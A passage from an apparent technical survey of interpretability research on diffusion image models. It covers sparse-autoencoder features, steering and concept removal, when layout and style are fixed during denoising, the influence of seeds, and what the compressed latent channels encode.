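Small classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained on the same layers provide better evidence. The classifiers identified the breed in 88.6% of photographs using activations from the second enlarging stage, and in 70.0% using those from the bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 84.7% and 56.8%.

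The best noise level also depended on the task. Features for breeds were purest at step 25 of 1,000, when the image is almost clean, while bottleneck features for the varied objects were purest at step 200. Noise presumably hides fine details before it hides shapes.

In DiT, an early diffusion transformer, the middle of the network was best for distinguishing breeds, and block 14 matched Stable Diffusion 1.5's score of 88.6%. Kim and colleagues found no clear information about location in DiT when they plotted the three directions along which its activations vary most. But such a plot can miss a lot, and ConceptAttention located objects well in FLUX.1, another diffusion transformer.

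All of this is readout evidence from photographs, since Kim and colleagues did not change any features during generation.

### Drawing what a feature responds to

Researchers usually interpret a feature from the images that activate it most, but those images may share several properties, so it can be unclear which one the feature represents. Feature visualization, an older method, creates a new image by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the feature as active as possible. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted this method to latent diffusion models in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* and called the result latent visualization by optimization.

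The original method has several problems in these models. The optimization tends to find fine noise patterns that activate a feature strongly but that people can't recognize, and backpropagating through each convolutional layer can add a checkerboard pattern. Optimizing pixels also requires backpropagating through the autoencoder that compresses the image, which makes the process about ten times slower. Optimizing the latent image instead can push its values outside the range the decoder can handle, which makes the picture oversaturated. The denoising network is also trained on inputs with a certain amount of noise at each step, and a feature may respond to different things at different steps.

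The new method deals with these problems as follows:

1. It records how often a feature is among the 20 most active at each step and selects up to three peaks. Each peak gets its own visualization.
2. It generates a starting image by adding the feature's direction during an ordinary run, so that the optimization begins with something that looks like a picture.
3. It adjusts the latent image directly, in 100 small steps that raise the feature's activation. Only the final result goes through the decoder.
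4. Before each pass through the network, it can add fresh noise in the amount that belongs to the chosen denoising step.
5. It suppresses fine patterns by smoothing the adjustments and by slightly shifting, rotating and scaling the latent image each time.
6. It penalizes latent images with unusual values:

$$R_{\text{range}} = \mathrm{mean}\big(\max(|z|-3,\,0)^2\big), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\mathrm{mean}(z)| + |\mathrm{sd}(z) - 1|$$

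In the first average, a value of 3.5 in the latent image $z$ adds 0.25 to the sum, while a value of 2.9 adds nothing. The second penalty keeps the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1, their usual values for a latent image. For example, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3 give a penalty of 0.5.

Every test without the starting image ended in noise. The matching noise in the fourth step made some pictures clearer and others worse, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried each feature with and without it and kept the better version.

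They tested the method on one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on artistic styles and compared single neurons with sparse features. One neuron's picture mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another neuron gave butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the others. The sparse features gave clearer pictures, including a human figure, roses and cables. Feature 9984 produced diagonal strokes with every seed, and the images that activated it had little in common except a diagonal composition that would be easy to miss.

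Sparse features did better in the comparison, but the researchers judged this themselves from a few pictures. The paper says it covers the first 30 neurons and the first 30 sparse features, yet five of the six sparse features it shows are numbered between 9984 and 10538. These examples cannot show what share of the dictionary would give clear pictures.

The pictures also push features far beyond their normal activity. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that optimized images can drift away from natural images in this way. They also find that if researchers instead choose the images that activate a feature most, a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. Their experiments use an image recognition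 model, but both problems could arise with any sparse feature.

### What the features leave out

The usual measure of an autoencoder's accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. In SDXL Turbo's composition block, 10 active features explained 62.8% of the variance with a dictionary of 640 features and 73.7% with a dictionary of 5,120. In the other three blocks, the larger dictionary explained 59% to 67%. The unexplained part may matter for the image, so Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with its reconstruction.

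A high score can also be misleading, especially in diffusion transformers. Suppose one neuron out of 1,152 has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1 each. An autoencoder that copies only that neuron explains about 90% of the variance without capturing any information from the other 1,151.

FLUX.1 has a similar imbalance. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the variation in the model's activations lies in a few dozen directions. The paper's first autoencoders explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were dead. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

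In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders, each with 18,432 features, on two diffusion transformers. One explained 99.97% of the variance using only 1.5% of its features.

There is also no single correct list of features. A larger dictionary may split a feature for dogs into several for different breeds. A general feature may also fail to respond when a more specific one covers the same case, so an "animal" feature may not respond to elephants. Surkov and colleagues cite early work in which different training runs produced largely the same features. Xu and colleagues cite a later study of language models in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features from different random starting points. They trained each of their own autoencoders only once, so their results do not show how stable the features are in image models.

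The labels are uncertain too, because they usually describe only the images that activate a feature most. Shabalin and colleagues had the language model Gemini describe a feature from such images and then judge whether other images fitted the description. Sparse features scored higher than most neurons, although a few neurons scored very high. The test covered only active features and their strongest examples, and the researchers warn that Gemini may have relied on simple properties such as colour. In SDXL Turbo, features were inactive in 40% of the images generated from prompts that matched their labels. A label that fits the strongest examples may therefore be a poor guide to when the feature is active, although some of those images may not have followed the prompt.

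### Steering compared with simpler methods

In FLUX.1 Schnell, Shabalin and colleagues could steer images with sparse features only when the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps caused visible flaws, so they steered only at the first five. Subtracting features removed only small details.

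Xu and colleagues ran a larger test on three diffusion transformers. They use SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to encode the image patches that activate each feature. To turn a dress red, they subtract the encoding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and choose the feature whose patch encoding best matches the difference. They then add that feature's direction to the activations only at the positions of the dress.

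For comparison, they generated the desired image from its own prompt and used the plain difference between the two runs' activations. The table shows the gain in SigLIP 2's match between the region and the request, and the visual change outside the region, both multiplied by 1,000. The figures for sparse features are from the autoencoder with the highest gain:

| Model | Gain, plain difference | Gain, one sparse feature | Outside change, plain difference | Outside change, one sparse feature |
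|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 60 | about 55 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 219 | 242 |

A single sparse feature achieved 78% to 86% of the gain, even though the method doesn't use the desired image. When that image is available, the plain difference has a stronger effect, and in the two SANA models it also disturbs the rest of the picture less. The gains are probably somewhat inflated for both methods, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each image by the same score they report. They also used SigLIP 2 to select the sparse features. The results table doesn't include a random direction as a control.

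Removing a concept is harder than adding one. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, 2026) examined steering methods that multiply a feature's coefficient by a negative number. When they tried to remove horses from Stable Diffusion 1.5, weak steering left the horse in place and strong steering damaged the picture. Steering also gave the activations a wider and flatter distribution than normal.

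Their alternative uses the features only to find the horse. Wherever a horse feature is more active than its average, they replace the whole activation with one from a random position elsewhere in the same image. On a benchmark for removing objects while keeping everything else, this scored up to 95.33%, 3.82% better than earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders. The network itself produced each replacement activation, but a patch of sky in the middle of a field may still be an unusual combination. *PEAK* (2026) instead uses sparse features to guide changes to the model's weights.

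Studies of steering language models with sparse features have produced conflicting results. Xu and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which this method did worse than prompting and other simple methods. *Steering LLMs?*, however, reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The choice of features may be one reason for the difference. Another study cited by Xu and colleagues found that the features that respond to a concept are not always the ones that produce it, and that selecting features by their effect on the output improves steering.

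### What a successful edit establishes

If adding a feature's direction reliably puts glasses on a face, and adding random directions of the same size does not, the later layers respond specifically to that direction. As with edits to whole components, this gives control over the image but does not show that the network normally uses this feature to generate glasses.

To explain a particular image, one has to weaken a feature that was active when the model generated it. Surkov and colleagues did this for a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Weakening one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and weakening another changed the suit. But they subtracted six times each feature's activation, when subtracting it once would have cancelled it. This pushed the features well below zero, and the encoder never produces negative values.

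For the blue cube, a careful test would cancel the "blue" feature exactly, and only at the cube's positions. If the cube then lost its colour, but stayed blue when other equally active features were cancelled instead, this would show that the "blue" feature contributed to the error. Explaining why the feature was active there would still require tracing it back through the earlier layers to the prompt and the noise.

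## When in the denoising process the image is decided

A researcher testing whether the "blue" feature made the cube blue also has to choose when to cancel it. The denoising network runs dozens of times to generate an image, and a change that transforms the image at an early step may have almost no effect at a later one.

The prompt, seed and settings fully determine the image, so in one sense it is already decided when a run begins. A claim that a feature is decided by a certain step can mean that the feature is visible in the unfinished image by then, that a probe can predict it from the activations, or that interventions can no longer change it. These tests can give different steps.

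### Why coarse structure survives more noise

Generation counts down from step 1,000, so the high-numbered steps come first. How much the network can work out at a step depends on how much of a picture is still recognisable at that noise level. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

This is the squared weight of the picture in the mixture divided by the squared weight of the noise. The table uses CompVis's published noise schedule. Its last column is for the average over a 16 by 16 region where every position has the same clean value. The noise differs randomly from position to position, so averaging the 256 positions divides its variance by 256 and leaves the clean value unchanged.

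| Step | Weight of picture | Weight of noise | Ratio at one position | Ratio for the region's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 98 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 3.1 | 790 |

At step 800, a detail one position wide disappears in the noise, but the average of a large region remains clear. The network can therefore work out large shapes long before small ones.

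Real images strengthen this effect. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) explains that coarse patterns in these images are stronger than fine ones, while the noise is equally strong at every scale.

*Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the ratio to divide generation into stages. Its models denoise pixels, not latent images. In a first test, the researchers added noise to photographs of faces and measured how different the results looked. At high ratios, two noisy copies of one face looked much more alike than noisy copies of two different faces. The gap in similarity faded as the ratio fell from 1 to 0.01.

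In a second test, Choi and colleagues added noise to an image and had a trained model restore it. When the ratio was below 0.01, the restored image shared only coarse properties with the original, such as the overall colours. Between 0.01 and 1 it shared recognisable content, and above 1 it looked identical. They call these the coarse, content and clean-up stages. Giving the clean-up stage less weight in training improved the FID for faces from 7.86 to 6.92, which supports their view that this stage contributes little that people notice.

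On CompVis' schedule, the two thresholds fall near steps 935 and 355. A run of 50 evenly spaced steps would have about three steps in the coarse stage, 29 in the content stage and 18 in the clean-up stage. These figures are only a rough guide, because compression has already removed some fine detail from a latent image, and its thresholds may differ from those for pixels.

Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, looked for the same order in a trained U-Net. They masked random parts of the noisy input at each step and measured how much the output changed. In early steps, the output depended most on regions with recognisable content, such as an object's head. In later steps, it depended most on regions with fine detail.

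### The provisional clean image

To see what a run has produced so far, researchers usually compute the provisional clean image, which papers often call the "predicted $x_0$". As a formula, with $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's noise prediction, it is

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early in the run, the formula for estimating the clean value divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the predicted noise. In the earlier example, the clean value was 0.8, the noise was −1.0 and the predicted noise was −0.9, which gave an estimate of 0.63 at step 500. At step 800, the noisy value is 0.19 × 0.8 − 0.98, or about −0.83, and the same prediction error gives an estimate of only about 0.3. At step 200, the estimate is 0.74.

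Even a perfect network would predict a blurred image early on. Training minimises the squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of all the clean images that could be behind the noise. If a position would have the value 0.8 in half of them and −0.4 in the other half, the best prediction is 0.2, which matches neither. A cube that might end up on the left or on the right appears as a faint smear in both places. In an ordinary run, guidance pushes the provisional image away from this average.

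The provisional image also omits much of the information in the network's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1, the network outputs 16,384 numbers, while its bottleneck alone has 81,920 activations. These activations may indicate that a cube is more likely to appear on the left even when the provisional image, which is an average, shows no cube.

### Layout at the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found evidence for this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline every object. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's outline.

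They then predicted the layout of new images. At each position, they took the most active features and combined the meanings of their labels. Positions whose combined meaning was close to a noun in the prompt, such as "church", formed the predicted mask for that noun.

At the first step, masks from the bottleneck overlapped the objects in the finished images by about 26%. In the paper's example of several men walking among palm trees, the provisional clean image at that step shows nothing recognisable. The overlap rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the vision models' outlines were imperfect.

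An overlap of 26% is modest. In Tang and colleagues' test of DAAM, a mask covering the whole image scored about 20%, although on different images. Many objects tend to appear near the centre, so a fixed guess for each kind of object, based on its usual position, might do fairly well. The masks would have to beat that guess to show that the first step contains information about the particular image. The bottleneck's grid of 8 by 8 positions also limits the score, and the layer Tinaz and colleagues examined in the enlarging half gave more accurate masks.

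### Changing the image at different steps

Tinaz and colleagues also tested when they could still change the image. To move an object, they added its features to the bottleneck activations in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one feature, such as "cartoon", at every position. They made these changes during the first 40% of the run, the next 40% or the last 20%.

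| Part of the run | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

For moving objects, chance is 25%. The figures for style count any gain in CLIP similarity as a success, so even an irrelevant change might succeed about half the time. (The paper's text swaps the early and final figures for style, and the table above follows the paper's own table.)

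Changes early in the run moved the objects, but adding a style feature then rearranged the scene without giving it the style. In the middle of the run, style features changed the style effectively and preserved the layout. An attempt at this stage to move a large book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a second book. Changes in the final part of the run altered only small textures.

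Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is final by the middle of the run. But their comparison is somewhat uneven, because they set the strength of the edits meant to move objects to 4,000 early on, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Stronger edits in the middle might have moved more objects, though edits at 400 already distorted the picture.

The three tests therefore give different results for the position of an object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A probe can predict the position to some extent at the first step, when nothing is visible, yet an intervention can still change it during the first 40% of the run. An accurate early prediction holds only if nobody intervenes. Whether the position can still be changed at a given step depends on the kind and strength of the intervention.

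### How late a new prompt still works

Another way to find out when a feature becomes fixed is to change the prompt during the run. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, start with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the run finish. A vision-language model then judges whether the person looks old. Repeating this with 100 seeds gives the success rate for each switching point:

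$$C(t_s) = \frac{\text{images that show the concept after a switch at } t_s}{\text{all images with a switch at } t_s}$$

The study tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1 Dev. It left out seeds that produced the concept even with the neutral prompt. Where too few seeds remained, it used guidance to steer the first part of the run away from the concept.

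Changes to style, weather, season and time of day needed an early switch. Changes to age and gender worked with a later switch, and accessories such as glasses could be added later still. Adding an accessory still worked in half the cases when the switch came 54% of the way through the run in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59% in SDXL and 47% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Unusual combinations needed an earlier switch. The models could add a baby to a playground later in the denoising process than they could add one to a bus stop. They could also add medical scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to a person in the street.

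Sammani and colleagues report that models trained with rectified flow, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, fix concepts earlier than the others. But models can have different amounts of noise at the same fraction of a run. At the halfway point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.38 on Stable Diffusion's older schedule and 1 on a straight-line schedule without further adjustments, which mixes picture and noise equally at that point. A comparison at equal noise levels would show how much of the difference comes from the schedule.

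To remove "old" from the prompt and still change the result, the switch to the neutral version usually had to come considerably earlier than the switch that added it. This makes sense because "a photo of a person" also correctly describes an old person, so the neutral prompt does not steer the image away from the age already taking shape. The point at which age becomes fixed therefore depends on whether the switch adds "old" or removes it.

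The result for style seems to contradict Tinaz and colleagues, who could change style best in the middle of the run. However, both the models and the interventions differ. A new prompt acts from the switch until the end of the run, while the style feature acted only during one part of it. If style forms mainly between 30% and 60% of the way through, a switch at 50% would miss most of that period and fail. Style would then seem to be fixed early, even though an edit confined to the middle would work well.

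### Predicting a bad image from early attention

DAAM adds up attention over the whole run, which hides how the maps change. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* looks at them step by step, for 60 prompts with 16 seeds each in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It measures how widely a word's attention is spread with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at position $i$. Attention spread evenly over four positions has an entropy of 1.39, and attention with 97% at one of them has an entropy of 0.17. Early in the run, attention was broad and the maps shifted a good deal from one step to the next. Later they changed little. The paper's interface divides the run into four phases, from exploration to refinement, but this is a way of presenting the data and not evidence that the network works in four phases.

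Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, used early maps to predict how good the finished image would be. In FLUX.1, a word whose attention stayed scattered often belonged to an object that came out badly or not at all, such as the building blocks in a playroom. They trained a small convolutional network on the maps from 15,000 prompts to predict the finished image's score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on 5,000 new prompts (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), for runs of 25 steps:

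| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A fifth of the way through denoising, the prediction was already almost as good as it would become. This holds for a U-Net and two diffusion transformers, so early signs of the result also appear in newer models.

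But some prompts are harder than others whatever the seed, and the predictor's scores may partly reflect that difficulty. Comparing seeds for the same prompt is a fairer test for a single run. When Cui and colleagues used the predictor to choose among ten seeds per prompt, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.1. The CLIP score in FLUX.1, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, hardly changed (31.37 and 31.41). The high correlations therefore probably overstate how well early attention predicts which of several images from one prompt will be best.

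### What the seed contributes

The clearest way to study the starting noise is to keep it fixed and vary the prompt. *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20,000 noise samples and 25 prompts for five kinds of object. The noise had four numbers per position, as in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. For nearly 10% of the samples, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place with all five sports-ball prompts.

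Ban and colleagues attribute this to "trigger patches", areas of the noise where objects tend to form. When they cut out the strongest of these patches and inserted them into other noise, an object appeared at the new location in 44.5% of cases, compared with 8.5% when they filled the area with fresh random noise.

An object detector trained on the noise alone predicted where objects would appear better than one trained with shuffled answers (a precision score of 0.325 against 0.201). When it also had to name the object, the score fell to 0.091. The noise patches seem to influence where an object goes, while the prompt determines what it is.

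In a small test, the prompt asked for an object on the right, and the noise had a strong patch on the right, a strong patch on the left, or several scattered ones:

| Noise | Object on the right | Object on the left | One on each side | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the right | 63.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
| Patch on the left | 35.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Scattered patches | 25.0% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

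When the noise and the prompt disagreed, each prevailed about equally often. The test used only one noise sample of each type, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about noise in general. In a larger test with 5,000 images, choosing noise whose patch matched the prompt raised the share of correctly placed objects from 57% to 84%.

The seed also affects whether the image contains the right number of objects. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) compared five seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 480 prompts that asked for four objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. With new kinds of objects, the best seed reached 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Some seeds tend to produce a two-by-two arrangement, which makes it easier to draw four separate objects, while others crowd the objects into a small area.

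*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes about 46 million images generated from 1,024 seeds with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. A classifier could identify the seed that produced an image with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds often produced greyscale images or images with a border. For a given kind of object, location, size and depth depended largely on the seed, even when the adjective in the prompt changed.

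The paper also reports that switching seeds partway through the run had no visible effect, and concludes that the starting noise matters far more than noise added later. But the test used DDIM, which is normally deterministic, so the switch probably could not have changed anything. Later noise could still matter with a scheduler that adds fresh noise at each step.

The coarse patterns in the noise seem to have the most influence. According to *Colorful-Noise* (2026), they largely set the overall structure and colours, and replacing them with a simple colour map gives control over both. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes a network that learned to improve starting noise. The network mostly added faint coarse patterns, which acted as a first layout.

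CompVis' schedule may explain this. Even the noisiest training examples, at step 1,000, contain the picture with a weight of about 0.07. The signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.0047 at a single position, but about 1.2 for the average over 16 by 16 positions. A coarse pattern in these examples was therefore often a trace of a real picture. In generation, the starting noise contains no picture, but the network may treat a chance pattern in it as such a trace.

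### What the prompt cannot explain

Like the text embedding, the prompt cannot explain why one seed gives a red cube and another a blue one. Removing the word "red" and regenerating the image from the same noise shows what the word does with that noise. Its effect may differ with other noise, just as "on the right" worked better when the noise already favoured the right.

In general, we also can't assign the prompt and the noise fixed shares of responsibility for the image. If an object appears on the right only when the prompt mentions it and the noise has a suitable patch there, neither is enough on its own.

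For the blue cube, a first check is to generate a hundred images from the same prompt with different seeds. If 90 have a blue cube, the prompt and the network's weights explain most of the error. If only five do, the explanation has to include what is special about the noise in those five runs. One candidate is a coarse bluish pattern where the cube formed, since such patterns influence colour. Transplanting that area of the noise into a run that gave a red cube would test this explanation.

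## What the compressed latent image contains and what the decoder adds

After the last denoising step, Stable Diffusion 1's decoder turns the latent image into a picture with 48 times as many numbers. If a shop sign in the picture is unreadable, the denoising network may have failed to form the letters, or the latent image may have been too small to store them.

### Three things called latent space

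Papers use the term "latent space" inconsistently. Lakhani and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

| Meaning | Their label | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| The noisy image during denoising | X-space | Models that denoise pixels |
| The compressed latent image | Z-space | Latent diffusion models |
| The denoising network's activations | H-space | Both |

For example, *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses "latent space" to mean activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. Its models denoise pixels, so the paper has no evidence that a direction in Stable Diffusion's latent image stands for smiling, though the title could easily be read that way.

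*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) compares decoding the latent image to decompressing a JPEG file. In some older image generators, one short vector determines the whole picture, and a vector halfway between two others gives a mixture of their pictures. From a few examples, Schaerf finds no such order in the latent image. Even if the latent image does lack this order, the network's activations may still be well organised.

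### How the autoencoder learns

The comparison with a JPEG file fits the autoencoder's training, which rewards accurate copies of pictures and makes no use of captions. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, write the objective as

$$\min_{E,D}\;\max_{C}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{rec}} + \beta\, L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}\big]$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $C$ a critic, a third network that developers need only for training. The loss has three parts:

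- **Reconstruction.** $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares each picture $x$ with its decoded copy. It is mainly a perceptual loss, which compares the activations that the two pictures cause in a pretrained recognition network.
- **Realism.** The critic looks at patches and tries to tell copies from real photographs, and the autoencoder learns to fool it. Rombach and colleagues included this adversarial loss because comparing pixels alone leads to blurry copies.
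- **Distribution.** For each number in the latent image, the encoder produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. $L_{\text{reg}}$ pulls them towards 0 and 1, and for one number it is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1)$.

The last part of the loss is very weak. For a number with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1, the penalty is ½ × (4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 3.81. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight $\beta$ as only about 10⁻⁶, so this penalty adds about 0.000004 to the loss. Some earlier autoencoders used weights above 1, which encourage each number to represent a separate property, but Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has little pressure to do this.

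The adversarial loss rewards patches that look real, even if they don't match the original image. Where the latent image lacks detail, the decoder can therefore fill in plausible texture. The exact strands of hair in a portrait may come from the decoder, in which case studying the denoising network would not explain them.

### What the four channels hold

Stable Diffusion 1's latent image has four channels, so each position holds four numbers. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 plain-coloured images and averaged each channel over all positions. Three directions accounted for 99.8% of the variation in these averages. One mostly follows brightness, and the other two form a colour wheel, with green opposite magenta and blue opposite orange. Brightness depends mainly on channels 1 and 2, and hue on channels 3 and 4.

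They then encoded 80 grey patterns, set some channels to zero and decoded the rest. They scored the results with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The full latent image scored 0.486 and an empty one 0.352. Channel 1 alone recovered 72% of that difference and channel 4 alone recovered 56%, so channel 4 seems to carry shape as well as colour. Channel 2 recovered 4%. The paper also reports 4% for channel 3, but its scores imply less than 1%.

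These shares are rough. Even the full latent image scored below 0.5, perhaps because the patterns look so unlike photographs. By average squared error, channel 3 alone (0.062) came closer to the originals than all four channels together (0.072).

### Colour without the decoder

A weighted sum of the channels gives a small colour preview without running the decoder. For SDXL, TimothyAlexisVass (2024), in *Explaining the SDXL latent space*, uses this approximation, with colours from 0 to 255:

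$$\begin{aligned}
R &= 150 + 60z_1 - 60z_2 + 25z_3 - 70z_4\\
G &= 140 + 60z_1 - 5z_2 + 15z_3 - 50z_4\\
B &= 130 + 60z_1 + 10z_2 - 5z_3 - 35z_4
\end{aligned}$$

If the four values at a position are 0.5, −1, 0 and 0, the RGB colour is (240, 175, 150), a salmon pink. Changing the second value to 1 gives (120, 165, 170), a greyish cyan. TimothyAlexisVass therefore labels the channels brightness, cyan to red, lime to purple, and pattern. The last label is incomplete, because raising the fourth value by 1 also darkens the colour by lowering its red, green and blue values.

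A forum post, *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, gives similar weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Raising channel 3 lowers red and raises green and blue, and raising channel 4 lowers blue the most. This agrees well with the colour wheel that Arias and colleagues found by a different method. Neither set of weights comes with an accuracy measurement, and the forum post describes its preview as slightly undersaturated.

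### Moving and mixing latent values

Santamaria and colleagues added a constant to one channel at every position and decoded the result, using the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Small shifts changed only the colours, but larger ones also changed edges and textures. In these models a single channel usually affects a mixture of colours, and two channels may both turn a picture green. Channel labels like those for SDXL are therefore a simplification, and investigators have to look for directions that combine several channels.

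They also tested how well a linear map approximates the decoder. The map accounted for 70% to 76% of the real decoder's output on images of 64 by 64 pixels, but on patches of 16 by 16 pixels it accounted for only 41% with SDXL and 47% with Stable Diffusion 3. A perfectly linear decoder would turn the average of a cube's and a sphere's latent images into a double exposure of the two. The real decoder is linear enough that its output should look more like a double exposure than like a rounded cube.

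Pach and colleagues used colour directions to change images as FLUX.1 Dev generated them. They left the colour out of the prompt and shifted the latent image towards the desired colour at step 9 of 50. The objects came out in that colour in 72% of cases, compared with 9% without the shift and 79% with the colour in the prompt. Shifting only the object's positions in the latent image produced the desired colour in 68% of cases.

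A shift at the last step made the colour look like a thin layer on the surface, but a shift at step 9 still let the denoising network blend the colour into the scene. For example, the reflection of a crystal ball on a table changed colour with the ball.

Pach and colleagues also predicted final colours from unfinished latent images. For pictures of plain walls, the average colour they predicted at step 10 was off by 9 on a scale of perceived colour difference, compared with 23 for decoding the noisy latent image. But they had calibrated their method on the same 26 walls, and for pictures of objects, both methods were off by 13. Decoding the provisional clean image would have been a fairer comparison.

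Santamaria and colleagues built a similar tool for requests with exact colour codes. On one set of colours, it raised FLUX.1's accuracy from 5.9% to 81.2%. Part of the gain may come from replacing the code in the prompt with the nearest colour name.

### What encoding and decoding lose

Researchers measure the losses by encoding a real photograph and decoding it without any denoising. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokBench* with 12,398 images of text and faces. For text, they took the words a recognition program could read in the originals and counted how many it still read exactly right after decoding. For faces, they scored how similar a face recognition network's vectors were before and after, with 1 meaning no difference.

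The table shows their results for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Small text has letters of about 5 to 10 pixels, and small faces are about 26 to 51 pixels long. The first row is a control in which they only resized the pictures.

| Autoencoder | Small text | Large text | Small faces | Large faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 92.5% | 98.9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SDXL, 4 channels | 16.5% | 91.2% | 0.31 | 0.87 |
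| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 16 channels | 56.6% | 97.3% | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, 16 channels | 70.3% | 98.0% | 0.71 | 0.98 |

A small letter covers about one position of the latent image, where SDXL has only four numbers to describe the letter's shape, its colour and the background. The program read letters of the same size in pixels more accurately at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, SDXL's native resolution, but it still read only 31.4% of the small words correctly.

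The move to 16 channels explains much of the improvement in later models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the 2024 paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, compares autoencoders with 4, 8 and 16 channels. Going from 4 to 16 raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed images from 25.1 to 28.6 decibels, which cut the squared error by more than half. The extra channels also give the denoising network more to predict, so larger networks benefit most from them. FLUX.2 has 32 channels.

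*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes another 16-channel autoencoder. In its developers' tests, it reproduced documents, slides and posters better than the autoencoders of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Separating decoder errors from denoising errors

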